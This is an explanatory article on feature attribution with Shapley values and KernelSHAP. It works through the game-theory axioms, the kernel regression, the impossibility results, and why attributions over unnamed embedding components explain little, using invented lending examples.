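# Shapley values and KernelSHAP: what they explain, what they assume, and why they say little about embedding inputs

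## What a feature attribution is, and what goes into a model

Feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It divides the prediction among the inputs, giving each a number for its part in the result. One of the most studied ways to do this is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it together. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies the rule to predictions, with the inputs as the players. KernelSHAP is the SHAP method that estimates these numbers for any model whose outputs a user can obtain.

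The early examples used named inputs, such as a passenger's sex or a patient's symptoms. Many models now take an embedding instead, which is a learned list of numbers that represents a text, an image or some other object. The individual numbers usually have no names. KernelSHAP still assigns each one an attribution, but it is much less clear what anyone learns from those attributions.

### One prediction, divided among its features

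For attribution, a model is a function that takes a fixed list of inputs, called features, and returns one number. For a classifier, that number can be the model's probability for a class the user picks. The function may be a short weighted sum or a very large neural network. In either case, f(x) denotes its output on input x.

A local explanation accounts for one value of f, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. Take an invented lender whose model scores loan applicants on five features. The average score among past applicants is 640, and one new applicant scores 611. A local explanation of the 611 might look like this:

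| Feature | This applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | £24,000 | −12 |
| Outstanding debt | £7,500 | −9 |
| Years with current employer | 6 | +4 |
| Missed payments, last two years | 1 | −15 |
| Age of oldest account | 11 years | +3 |

The five numbers add up to −29, which is the distance from 640 to 611. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define an attribution in just this way, as a list with one signed contribution per feature. The methods they survey mostly aim to make the list add up:

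f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₅

Here φ₀ is the starting value (640), and each later φ is the attribution for one feature. Attribution is also called "saliency", often in work on images, where the attributions form a heat map over the pixels.

Each number in the table is a difference from a starting point, so changing the starting point changes the numbers. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1 in the input being explained. If both features start at 0, each gets half the credit for the output of 1. If the first feature starts at 1 instead, the second gets all the credit. Both answers are correct for their starting points. Similarly, "income lowered the score by 12" describes a comparison with the lender's other applicants. Compared with a pool of poorer applicants, the same income might have raised the score.

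Hiding one feature at a time, with the others left in place, and measuring how far the prediction moves can miss features that matter. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1", which has the value 1. If either input is hidden, the result is still certain because the other input is 1. The procedure therefore finds that neither input contributes anything, which leaves the result unexplained.

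Their remedy was to consider every subset of the inputs. With both inputs hidden, and 0 and 1 equally likely for each, the expression has a 3/4 chance of being 1. Knowing either input makes this certain. By symmetry, the inputs share the rise of 1/4 equally, so each gets 1/8. This is each input's Shapley value, the change in the result when that input is added, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. Such redundancy is common in real data. Income and job title overlap, for example, so a model may predict nearly as well without one of them.

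### Explaining a model from the outside

Some models can be explained directly from their formulas. The naive Bayes classifier multiplies one probability term per feature, so taking logarithms turns its formula into a sum with one term for each feature value. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed such an explanation for a passenger on the *Titanic*. The prior chance of survival was 32%, and the model predicted 67% for this passenger. Being female accounted for the increase, while travelling third class lowered the prediction and being an adult lowered it slightly. The calculation relies on the structure of naive Bayes, so it would not work for a neural network.

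A model-agnostic method uses only the model's outputs on inputs the user chooses, not its gradients, weights or internal structure. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, described the practical advantages of this approach. A lender can replace its model without teaching its staff to read a new kind of explanation, and it can compare two very different models on the same terms. They also conceded that a model-agnostic explanation may be inadequate where law or ethics requires an exact one. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, lists sampling variability as another drawback. These methods usually query the model on a random sample of inputs, and a different sample gives somewhat different results.

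Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that a method that works from outside the model does not have to explain a prediction in terms of the model's own inputs. This advantage matters more for embeddings. If the model takes embeddings, the explanation can still be in words, as long as someone can remove words from the text and run the altered text through the whole system.

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, long before it was applied to models. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central solution concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to individual predictions in 2010, with feature values as the players, and in 2014 they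 published a version for regression models as well as classifiers. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), instead fitted a simple model to the complex model's outputs around one input. Later that year, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended the Shapley approach to cover other explanation methods. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the framework SHAP. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share the additive form above, and they introduced KernelSHAP, which obtains Shapley values from a regression like LIME's.

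### Attribution, cause and mechanism

The attributions in the loan table describe how the model scores applicants, which may differ from what causes them to repay. Suppose the lender's model had a sixth feature, whether the applicant gave a landline number, and that people with landlines had repaid more often because they tended to be older and more settled. A landline might then add 8 points to someone's score, and "+8" would be a correct account of the model, but installing a landline would not make anyone better able to repay. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Lundberg, warns against this mistake. It says that tools like SHAP are useful for explaining what a model is doing, but that people are tempted to use the output as a guide to what decision makers should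 change in the world. Sarpong and Commey argue more formally that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these associations are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which seldom hold.

The −12 is an average over many combinations of known and unknown features, so it does not even predict how the score would change if the applicant got a raise. A raise would change only income and leave the other four features the same.

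An attribution also does not describe how the model arrives at its output. A huge lookup table and a neural network could return the same score for every possible applicant, and a method that uses only outputs would have to give them identical attributions. Sarpong and Commey list this property, called implementation invariance, among the axioms of the field. It is desirable for many purposes, since an applicant has little reason to care how the lender's programmers wrote the code. But it also means that nobody can work back from "income: −12" to the steps of the computation. Sarpong and Commey use "interpretability" for a different property, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. A model can have almost no interpretability in that sense even when a full set of attributions is available for a prediction.

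An attribution only relates a function's output to its inputs, given a starting point and a rule for dividing credit among them. How useful it is to a reader depends heavily on what the inputs are.

### How text becomes numbers

A neural network does arithmetic, so text has to become numbers before the network can process it. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first layer of the network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Further layers transform these vectors and mix in information from the surrounding text, so that "bank" near "river" gets different numbers from "bank" near "loan". Often a final step, called pooling, reduces all the token vectors to a single vector of fixed length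 by averaging them or taking the largest value in each position.

A small example of averaging, with three tokens and invented vectors of only two components:

| Token | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| loan | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| refused | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| again | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **−0.2** |

All three words affect the 0.3, and no part of it comes from "refused" alone. Many other texts would also give 0.3 in that position. Real embeddings have several hundred components or more, and the texts they represent may be pages long.

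It matters a good deal for attribution at which stage the explained model takes its input.

Some models represent text with one vector per token. A sentence of 20 tokens with 500 numbers each has 10,000 numbers, grouped into 20 blocks, one per token. Someone explaining the model can treat each block as one feature, hide or reveal its 500 numbers together, and report 20 attributions, one for each token. This works best at the first layer. Opitz and colleagues warn that vectors from later layers are no longer equivalent to the input tokens, because the mixing of context can obscure what each token contributed. For example, much of the attribution given to the last-layer vector for "bad" may be due to the "not" before it.

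Other models are classifiers whose whole input is one pooled vector. Typically, an engineer runs a collection of documents through an existing embedding model, stores one vector for each document, and trains a classifier on the resulting table. Like the lender's table, it has a row for each case and a column for each feature, so KernelSHAP accepts it and returns one attribution per column. But the columns are identified only by their position in the vector, and the classifier's input no longer contains the words.

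Embedding components are unreadable because of how people usually train embeddings, but there are exceptions. Opitz and colleagues describe embeddings in which each component has a known meaning because it records the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether the text is about sports. In their judgement, these embeddings do not yet seem to perform as well as ordinary ones, probably because it is hard to find a set of questions that works across many kinds of text. Most systems therefore use embeddings in which training has shaped the vector as a whole and nobody has assigned a meaning to any single position.

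### Income and component 217

Suppose the lender also asks applicants for a letter, turns each letter into a pooled embedding, and scores the embedding with a second model. Two applicants ask why their scores were low. One hears that income lowered the score by 12, and the other hears that component 217 of the embedding did.

The lender can compute both answers with the same method and software, and with equal accuracy. The first applicant can use hers to check whether the lender recorded her income correctly, or to argue that income should weigh less for someone with no rent to pay. The second applicant cannot tell whether his value for component 217 is right, what a different value would have meant, or which sentences of his letter affected it. The lender's engineers probably cannot do much better. What must a feature be for its attribution to explain anything?

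When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they distinguished the features a model uses from interpretable data representations, and gave word embeddings as an example of features too complex for people to comprehend. In one of their experiments, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, which would normally be grounds for trusting it. But the explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. Anyone who knows English can see that these words have no bearing on religion and that the classifier had picked up a quirk of the message headers. Readers could not have recognised this if the same weights had been attached to components 12, 88 and 217 of an embedding.

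An explanation can use readable features even when the model's input is unreadable. In their paper on model-agnostic methods, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a neural network's favourable prediction for the sentence "This is not bad." The network took sentence embeddings as input, but the explanation assigned weights to words. Both "not" and "bad" received positive weight because only the two together accounted for the prediction. Attributions to the embedding's components would have explained the same prediction.

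Named features are not sufficient either. Ribeiro and colleagues doubted that any user could follow an explanation in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, even if the user could inspect every weight. They added that this depends on the audience, because a specialist can understand explanations that a layman cannot. Features that people understand may also be unable to explain a particular model. In their example, a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, and the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain its predictions because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

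SHAP users choose what counts as a feature. Lundberg and Lee define an explanation over binary variables, each marking a feature as present or absent, and a mapping converts these variables into an input the model can take. A feature can be a word, an image patch, an applicant's income or a single component of an embedding. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given mapping, only one set of attributions has certain desirable properties. This result holds for any mapping the user chooses, so it gives no reason to prefer words to embedding components.

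## What has been proved about the Shapley value

The uniqueness result that Lundberg and Lee apply to models comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can obtain together and how they might divide it. The usual set-up, given in Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007), starts with a finite set N of n players. Any group of them is a coalition, and a function v gives each coalition S a number v(S), its worth. A solution is a rule that takes the function v and returns a share for each player.

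In SHAP, the players are features, and the value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Someone has to define what it means for a feature to be absent, and the theorems about dividing v hold for any definition.

### The formula

An invented applicant scores 11 points above the lender's average under a model with three features. The table gives v for every coalition, in points above that average.

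| Features present | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Income | 6 |
| Savings | 4 |
| Years in job | 0 |
| Income, savings | 6 |
| Income, years in job | 6 |
| Savings, years in job | 6 |
| All three | 11 |

Income's Shapley value is the average change in v when income joins, taken over all six orders in which the three features can join one at a time. Income comes first in two of the orders and adds 6 in both. It adds 2 if only savings came before it, and 6 if only years in job did. In the remaining two orders it comes last and adds 5. The average of 6, 6, 2, 6, 5 and 5 is 5, so income's Shapley value is 5. The same calculation gives 4 for savings and 2 for years in job.

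Written as an average over orders, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders and P is the set of features that come before i in each. Many orders share the same P, so it is shorter to group them by coalition:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to order the features in S and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order the features after i. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

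Lundberg and Lee give this formula correctly when they describe an older regression method, but their main theorem combines the weights for coalitions without feature i with the differences for coalitions that contain i, v(S) − v(S without i). Taken literally, the weight for the full coalition then includes (−1)!, which is undefined. Serrano also sums over coalitions that contain i, but uses the matching weight, (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!.

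### Four axioms

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule, now called the Shapley value, satisfies four axioms. Serrano illustrates the value with a parliament of 100 seats, where a coalition of parties is worth 1 if it holds at least 51 seats and 0 otherwise. Some of his cases show how the axioms apply.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the worth of all the players together. In the lending example, 5 + 4 + 2 = 11.
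- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. Suppose two parties have 46 seats each, another has 5 and three more have 1 each. Any two of the three largest parties make a majority, so the party with 5 seats gets a third of the power, as much as each party with 46.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. If one party has 90 seats and five others have 2 each, the small parties never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, and they all get 0.
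- Additivity: the shares in the sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each. If a lender adds a repayment score to a fraud score, income's attribution in the total is its attribution in the repayment score plus its attribution in the fraud score.

Serrano describes the Shapley value as a normative solution, one that follows from principles about how a division ought to be made. He contrasts it with the core, the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by breaking away. When one party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each, the core is empty, because whatever the split, some coalition could do better by breaking away. The Shapley value still gives 1/3 to the large party and 2/15 to each of the others.

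When Shapley values are used for explanation, the axioms have to be justified as sensible accounting, because features have no claim to a fair share. That justification seems easy to accept for efficiency, symmetry and dummy, but additivity is more debatable. Serrano says it has the least normative content of the four and treats it as a mathematical convenience. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) offer a better reason for wanting it in models. They argue that attributions force a function into the form of a sum, so a method should at least preserve any additive structure the function already has.

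### Why only one rule satisfies them

The proof breaks any game into simple ones called unanimity games. In the unanimity game on a coalition T, a coalition has worth 1 if it contains every member of T, and 0 otherwise. Only one way of dividing the total worth of 1 among the players satisfies the axioms. Players outside T add nothing, so by the dummy axiom they get 0. Members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares. By efficiency the shares add up to 1, so each member gets 1/|T|. If the game is worth c instead of 1, each member gets c/|T|.

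Any game is a sum of such games, with one amount c for each coalition. The amount for a coalition T is v(T) minus the amounts for all smaller coalitions inside T, so the amounts are calculated from single players upwards. In the lending example, income alone is worth 6, savings alone 4, and the two together 6, so the amount for the pair is 6 − 6 − 4 = −4. The table shows every nonzero amount and the equal shares it is divided into.

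| Coalition | Amount | Income | Savings | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 6 | | |
| Savings | 4 | | 4 | |
| Income, savings | −4 | −2 | −2 | |
| Savings, years in job | 2 | | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **5** | **4** | **2** |

By additivity, each feature's share is the sum of its column, so any rule that satisfies the four axioms must produce these totals. The average over orders satisfies the axioms, so exactly one such rule exists. PolySHAP, a recent estimation method, still uses this decomposition. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026), PolySHAP fits an approximating function to v, then computes that function's Shapley values by dividing each amount by the size of its coalition and adding up the results for each feature. The paper's own newer method decomposes v differently.

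The table also shows how much the final list leaves out. Income's 5 combines 6 for income alone, half of an overlap with savings and a third of a three-way effect. Someone who sees only the 5 cannot recover these parts.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the value of a game v when applied only to v's own subgames, which restrict v to some of the players, and to the games that result from adding and subtracting those subgames. The proof therefore needs far fewer games. This bears on a possible objection to additivity, which is that it involves comparing the lender's model with other models that nobody has built.

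### Young's theorem and SHAP's three properties

Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, replaced the additivity and dummy axioms with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that if a game changes so that a player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, that player's share does not fall. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule with this property.

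Monotonicity implies that a player's share depends only on that player's own contributions, because if a player contributes the same amounts in two games, neither share can be lower than the other. The proof then returns to unanimity games. Years in job does not appear in the first three rows of the table, so deleting those rows simplifies the game without changing that player's contributions or share. Repeating this step determines the share of any player who is missing from at least one row. Players who appear in every row are interchangeable, so they split what is left equally.

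This is the version of uniqueness that SHAP relies on. Lundberg and Lee state three properties:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and the starting value add up to the prediction. This is efficiency.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input being explained gets 0. In a table where every feature has a value, this never comes into play. Lundberg and Lee include it to fit the game-theory proofs to their definition of an explanation.
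- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution should not decrease. This is Young's monotonicity.

Lundberg and Lee leave symmetry off the list because they consider it redundant in their setting, but there is a simple counterexample. One rule adds the features in the same order every time, say income, savings, years in job, and credits each with the change it makes on joining. In the lending example this gives 6, 0 and 5. The rule satisfies all three properties for any model, but it is not the Shapley value. Symmetry is therefore needed as a fourth condition to single out the Shapley value, though its omission does not affect the numbers that SHAP produces.

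### A positive attribution for a symptom that lowers the score

Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with the way people divide credit, using an invented model that computes a sickness score from two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with exactly one and 2 with both. The patient in the example has both, so the score to explain is 2.

If fever joins first, it adds 5. If it joins second, it changes the score from 5 to 2, a contribution of −3. Its Shapley value is

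½ × 5 + ½ × (2 − 5) = 1

and cough gets 1 by symmetry. The attributions add up to 2, as they should.

If the cough went away, the score would rise from 2 to 5, though someone who read "fever: +1, cough: +1" would probably expect it to fall. Each symptom raises the score when it is alone and lowers it when the other is present. The Shapley value averages these two effects, but only the second applies to this patient, who has both symptoms. In an ordinary game such players would refuse to cooperate, since either does better alone. Serrano notes that "efficiency" is a misleading name in games like this, where forming the full coalition wastes value.

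Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the Shapley value depends only on the difference between each coalition's worth and the worth of its complement, which consists of all the other players. "Fever only" and "cough only" are complements, and both have worth 5, so their difference is 0 and the 5 doesn't affect the attributions. The attributions would still be 1 and 1 if a single symptom gave a score of 500, or of 0. With a score of 0, losing the cough would lower the patient's score from 2 to 0, whereas with a score of 5 it would raise it from 2 to 5. Two models can therefore have the same attributions for the same patient even when losing a symptom would have opposite effects on their scores.

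### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) shows that this problem extends far beyond such toy models. Its theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and linearity is, roughly, additivity extended to weighted sums of models. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, in which a model can be changed near one input without changing much elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

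The theorem is about using attributions to infer how a model behaves near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues consider several such tasks. An analyst may want to know whether the output rises or falls when a feature changes slightly. An applicant may want recourse, meaning a change that would get a better decision. An auditor may want to find spurious features, which the model responds to but should ignore.

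The lender's income feature shows why attributions can fail at all of these. Suppose the model adds a separate term for income to the score, and SHAP fills in absent incomes with those of past applicants. The attribution to income is then the term's value at this applicant's income minus its average over past applicants. Say this is −12 at an income of £24,000. Between £23,000 and £25,000, the term could rise steeply in one model, fall steeply in another and stay flat in a third, yet have the same value at £24,000 in all three. Differences over such a narrow range hardly change the average, and small adjustments at other incomes can make the three averages equal. All three models then give income an attribution of −12.

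Suppose an analyst has to say whether a small raise would help. The attribution is −12 for both the rising and the falling model, so however she interprets it, she answers yes with the same probability p for both. She is right with probability p on the rising model and 1 − p on the falling model. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. In the theorem, each way of reading attributions is scored by its worst performance over the models of each kind, and by that measure none does better than guessing.

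Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and querying the model about it directly. To find out whether a raise would help, the lender can feed the model copies of the application with slightly different incomes and compare the scores. An auditor who wants to know about many nearby inputs can sample them and count how often the output changes.

Defenders of SHAP have some good replies, and the paper concedes much of what they need. One reply is that the theorem does not show that any Shapley value is wrong. The −12 is still income's correct share of the gap, and it was never a forecast of what a raise would do. That is true, but this defence gives up recourse as a use for attributions.

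Another reply is that the result concerns the worst case: it proves that misleading models exist, but a given lender's model may not be one of them. The theorem does not apply to linear models. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the features are independent, the attribution in a linear model is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Anyone who knows that the applicant's income is below average can therefore work out from a negative attribution that the score rises with income. An attribution of 0 is still ambiguous, because a feature at its average value gets 0 however large its weight. The same reply works for a model whose builder has forced the score never to fall as income rises, although the builder then already knows that a raise cannot hurt. In both cases the attribution is informative because the model is restricted, so a user who relies on this reply needs grounds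 for believing that the restriction holds.

Defenders of SHAP can also argue that a single list of attributions may suggest questions nobody had thought of, whereas a user who queries the model directly has to know what to ask. This is a reasonable case for using SHAP to decide what to test next. The number of evaluations is a weaker argument for SHAP. Each direct question needs its own evaluations, but model-agnostic attribution also works by querying the model. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for KernelSHAP in an experiment with images of handwritten digits.

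### Who the players are, and what v is

The axioms apply to a given list of players, and changing the list can change a player's value a lot. In the parliament where one party has 35 seats and five have 13 each, the large party's Shapley value is 1/3. If the five small parties merge, the new party has 65 seats and wins every vote alone, so the large party's value drops to 0 even though it still has 35 seats. Similarly, if the lender treats savings and years in job as a single feature, income's attribution rises from 5 to 5.5, with no change to the model or the applicant. Both attributions satisfy every axiom for their own list of players.

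The axioms also apply to v, while users usually care about the model f. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that under one common choice of v, a feature that the model never uses can receive a large attribution because its value carries information about features that the model does use. The dummy axiom still holds, since the feature does change v. Researchers have proposed many ways of building v from a model, and the uniqueness theorem applies to each v separately, so the same model can have different Shapley values depending on which v is chosen.

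## How KernelSHAP turns the calculation into a regression

The Shapley formula requires the worth of every coalition, and d features form 2^d coalitions. (From here on, d is the number of features and n is a number of samples.) Three features form 8 coalitions, ten form 1,024, and thirty form more than a billion. For an embedding with 768 components, the number of coalitions has 232 digits. Computing the worth of each coalition also usually takes many runs of the model, because the worth is an average over different ways of filling in the absent features.

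*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) surveys 24 algorithms that make the calculation feasible. Some are much faster because they exploit the structure of one type of model, such as decision trees. KernelSHAP works with any type of model. It relies on a theorem that the Shapley values are the solution to a regression, which a computer can solve approximately from a sample of coalitions.

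### LIME's fit and its hand-chosen weights

KernelSHAP takes the form of its regression from LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, each with some features removed, and runs the model on all of them. In a text, removing a word means setting its count to zero. In an image, LIME replaces a patch with the average of neighbouring pixels. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

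Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, so φᵢ is the amount the formula adds when feature i is present. The fit minimises the squared gap between g and the model's output, summed over the altered copies with a weight for each. It can also include a penalty to keep the formula short.

The weights determine how much each altered copy counts in the regression. LIME normally uses an exponential function of the copy's distance from the original input, so copies with more features removed count for less. The user sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Lundberg and Lee describe these choices as heuristic and point out that they do not lead to Shapley values.

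A small game shows the difference. Another invented applicant scores 10 points above the lender's average under a model with three features.

| Features present | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Income | 4 |
| Savings | 2 |
| Postcode | 0 |
| Income, savings | 10 |
| Income, postcode | 4 |
| Savings, postcode | 2 |
| All three | 10 |

Postcode adds nothing to any coalition, so its Shapley value is 0. Income adds 4 if it joins before savings and 8 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. Savings adds 2 if it joins before income and 6 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 4.

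Fitting LIME's formula to the same eight numbers, with no penalty and a weight that halves for each feature removed, gives income 6.67, savings 4.67 and postcode 0, with a starting value of −1.78. These add up to 9.56, although the score being explained is 10 and the true starting value is 0. If the weight instead falls to a quarter for each feature removed, income gets 7.2 and savings 5.2. Income adds 8 to the score when savings is present and 4 when it is absent, so income's attribution gets closer to 8 as more of the weight goes to nearly complete inputs. The explanation therefore depends on the user's choice of weights, even for the same model and applicant.

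### The Shapley kernel

One set of weights does return the Shapley values. For a coalition of s features out of d, the weight is

w(s) = (d − 1) / [C(d,s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d,s) is the number of coalitions of size s. This is the Shapley kernel. The theorem says that if φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_d minimise

Σ w(|S|) × [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ]²

then φ₁ to φ_d are the Shapley values of v. The outer sum runs over every coalition S except the empty and the full one, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. There is no penalty term, and the fit has to satisfy two constraints: φ₀ = v(∅), and all the φ's together add up to v(N), the worth of the full coalition.

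The constraints come from the same formula for the weights. When s = 0 or s = d, the denominator is 0 and the weight is infinite, so any error on the empty or full coalition would make the weighted error infinite. A computer cannot handle an infinite weight directly, so Lundberg and Lee recommend using the two constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns before fitting.

Fumagalli and colleagues credit the theorem to Charnes and colleagues in 1988. Lundberg and Lee rediscovered it in 2017 by asking which weights would make LIME's regression satisfy their three properties, and they noticed the equivalent result from econometrics while preparing their paper. Fumagalli and colleagues leave out the factor d − 1, which does not move the minimum because it multiplies every weight equally.

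In the three-feature game, the weight is 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3 for a single feature and 2/(3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3 for a pair. All six weights are equal, so we can ignore them. The starting value φ₀ is 0, and the three attributions must add up to 10. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) handles this kind of constraint by writing the last attribution in terms of the others, so here we replace postcode's φ₃ with 10 − φ₁ − φ₂.

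| Coalition | v | Fitted value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | φ₁ | 4 − φ₁ |
| Savings | 2 | φ₂ | 2 − φ₂ |
| Postcode | 0 | 10 − φ₁ − φ₂ | φ₁ + φ₂ − 10 |
| Income, savings | 10 | φ₁ + φ₂ | 10 − φ₁ − φ₂ |
| Income, postcode | 4 | 10 − φ₂ | φ₂ − 6 |
| Savings, postcode | 2 | 10 − φ₁ | φ₁ − 8 |

The sum of the squared errors is

(φ₁ − 4)² + (φ₁ − 8)² + (φ₂ − 2)² + (φ₂ − 6)² + 2(φ₁ + φ₂ − 10)²

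The sum of the first two terms is smallest when φ₁ is 6, halfway between 4 and 8. The sum of the next two is smallest when φ₂ is 4, halfway between 2 and 6. The last term is 0 whenever φ₁ and φ₂ add up to 10, as 6 and 4 do. So the fit gives income 6, savings 4 and postcode 0, the same as the Shapley formula.

### Why the weights have this shape

With three features the kernel is flat, so its shape first appears with four:

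| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 |

The weight is highest for the smallest and largest coalitions and lowest for those in the middle, and the difference grows quickly with the number of features. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 1/10 and a coalition of five has a weight of 1/700. The 20 coalitions of size 1 or 9, out of 1,022 in the fit, carry 39% of the total weight. LIME's weights, by contrast, are high only near the full input, so a coalition of one feature gets very little weight.

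The reason for the dip can be seen by comparing two features. Suppose the fit moves a little of the attribution from savings to income. The total stays the same, and the fitted value changes only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. These coalitions come in matched pairs, "T plus income" and "T plus savings", where T is some set of the other features. At the best fit, income's attribution minus savings' attribution must equal the weighted average, over all T, of

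v(T plus income) − v(T plus savings)

With four features, T can be empty, contain one of the other two features, or contain both. The coalitions being compared then have one, two or three members, with weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Two choices of T have one member, and their combined weight is 2 × 1/8 = 1/4, so each size of T counts equally. The Shapley kernel has this property for any number of features. Mid-sized coalitions get small individual weights because there are so many of them.

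Subtracting savings' Shapley value from income's gives the same average, in which each size of T has equal weight, shared equally among the sets of that size. The regression and the Shapley formula therefore give the same difference between any two features' attributions. Their attributions also have the same total, so each attribution must be the same. In the three-feature game, adding income to T instead of postcode changes the value by 4 − 0 = 4 when T is empty and by 10 − 2 = 8 when T contains only savings. The average is 6, which equals income's Shapley value minus postcode's, 6 − 0.

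### A linear fit does not assume a linear model

The formula that KernelSHAP fits is linear only in the presence or absence of each feature, so the model itself does not have to be linear. The score could rise and fall several times as income grows, and income would still have one attribution, which compares this applicant's income with the incomes in the background data.

The effects of different features don't have to be additive either. In the three-feature game, income and savings together are worth 4 points more than the sum of their separate values, so no additive formula can match every coalition. The best one gives income alone 6 points instead of 4, and savings alone 4 instead of 2. It makes the same errors when postcode is also present. The formula predicts v poorly, but its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, just as the average of 2 and 10 is exactly 6 even though neither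 number is close to 6.

Mayer and Wüthrich calculated a more strongly curved example with four players, whose game is

v(z) = exp(−0.5z₁ + 0.1z₂ + 0.8z₃ − 0.2z₄) − 1

The third player adds 1.23 to the empty coalition but only 0.67 to a coalition of the other three. The regression on all 14 intermediate coalitions returned the exact Shapley values, about −0.60, 0.12, 0.94 and −0.24. Fumagalli and colleagues explain the general result geometrically. The additive formulas that match v on the empty and full coalitions form a flat surface within the space of all games, and the Shapley value is the point on that surface closest to v, with distance weighted by the kernel.

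The coefficients are exact only if the fit uses every coalition. If it uses just the three single features, the best attributions are 5.33, 3.33 and 1.33. If it uses just the three pairs, they are 6.67, 4.67 and −1.33. Both fits give postcode a nonzero attribution when it should have none. The errors in the two fits cancel because each pair is the complement of a single feature, which is why some versions of KernelSHAP sample each coalition together with its complement.

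Mayer and Wüthrich show that for an additive game, where features don't interact, KernelSHAP's estimate is exact as soon as the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine all the coefficients. So interactions between features affect how many coalitions KernelSHAP needs for an accurate estimate, even though they don't change the value being estimated.

Both faulty sets of attributions above add up to 10. The constraint guarantees this total for any sample, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual attributions are correct.

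### The algorithm step by step

Covert and Lee (2021) clearly describe the sampling version in *Improving KernelSHAP*. The user supplies a model, an input to explain, some background data and the number of samples, n.

1. Fix the two ends. The model's output for the input is v(N), and its average output over the background data is v(∅).
2. Draw n coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. One way is to draw a size s with probability proportional to 1/[s(d − s)], then pick a random coalition of that size. Coalitions with high weights come up more often, so each draw counts equally in the fit.
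3. Build the altered inputs. For each coalition, copy every row of the background data and overwrite the present features with their values from the input being explained. The absent features keep their background values.
4. Run the model on these rows and average the outputs. The average is v for that coalition.
5. Solve the constrained regression.

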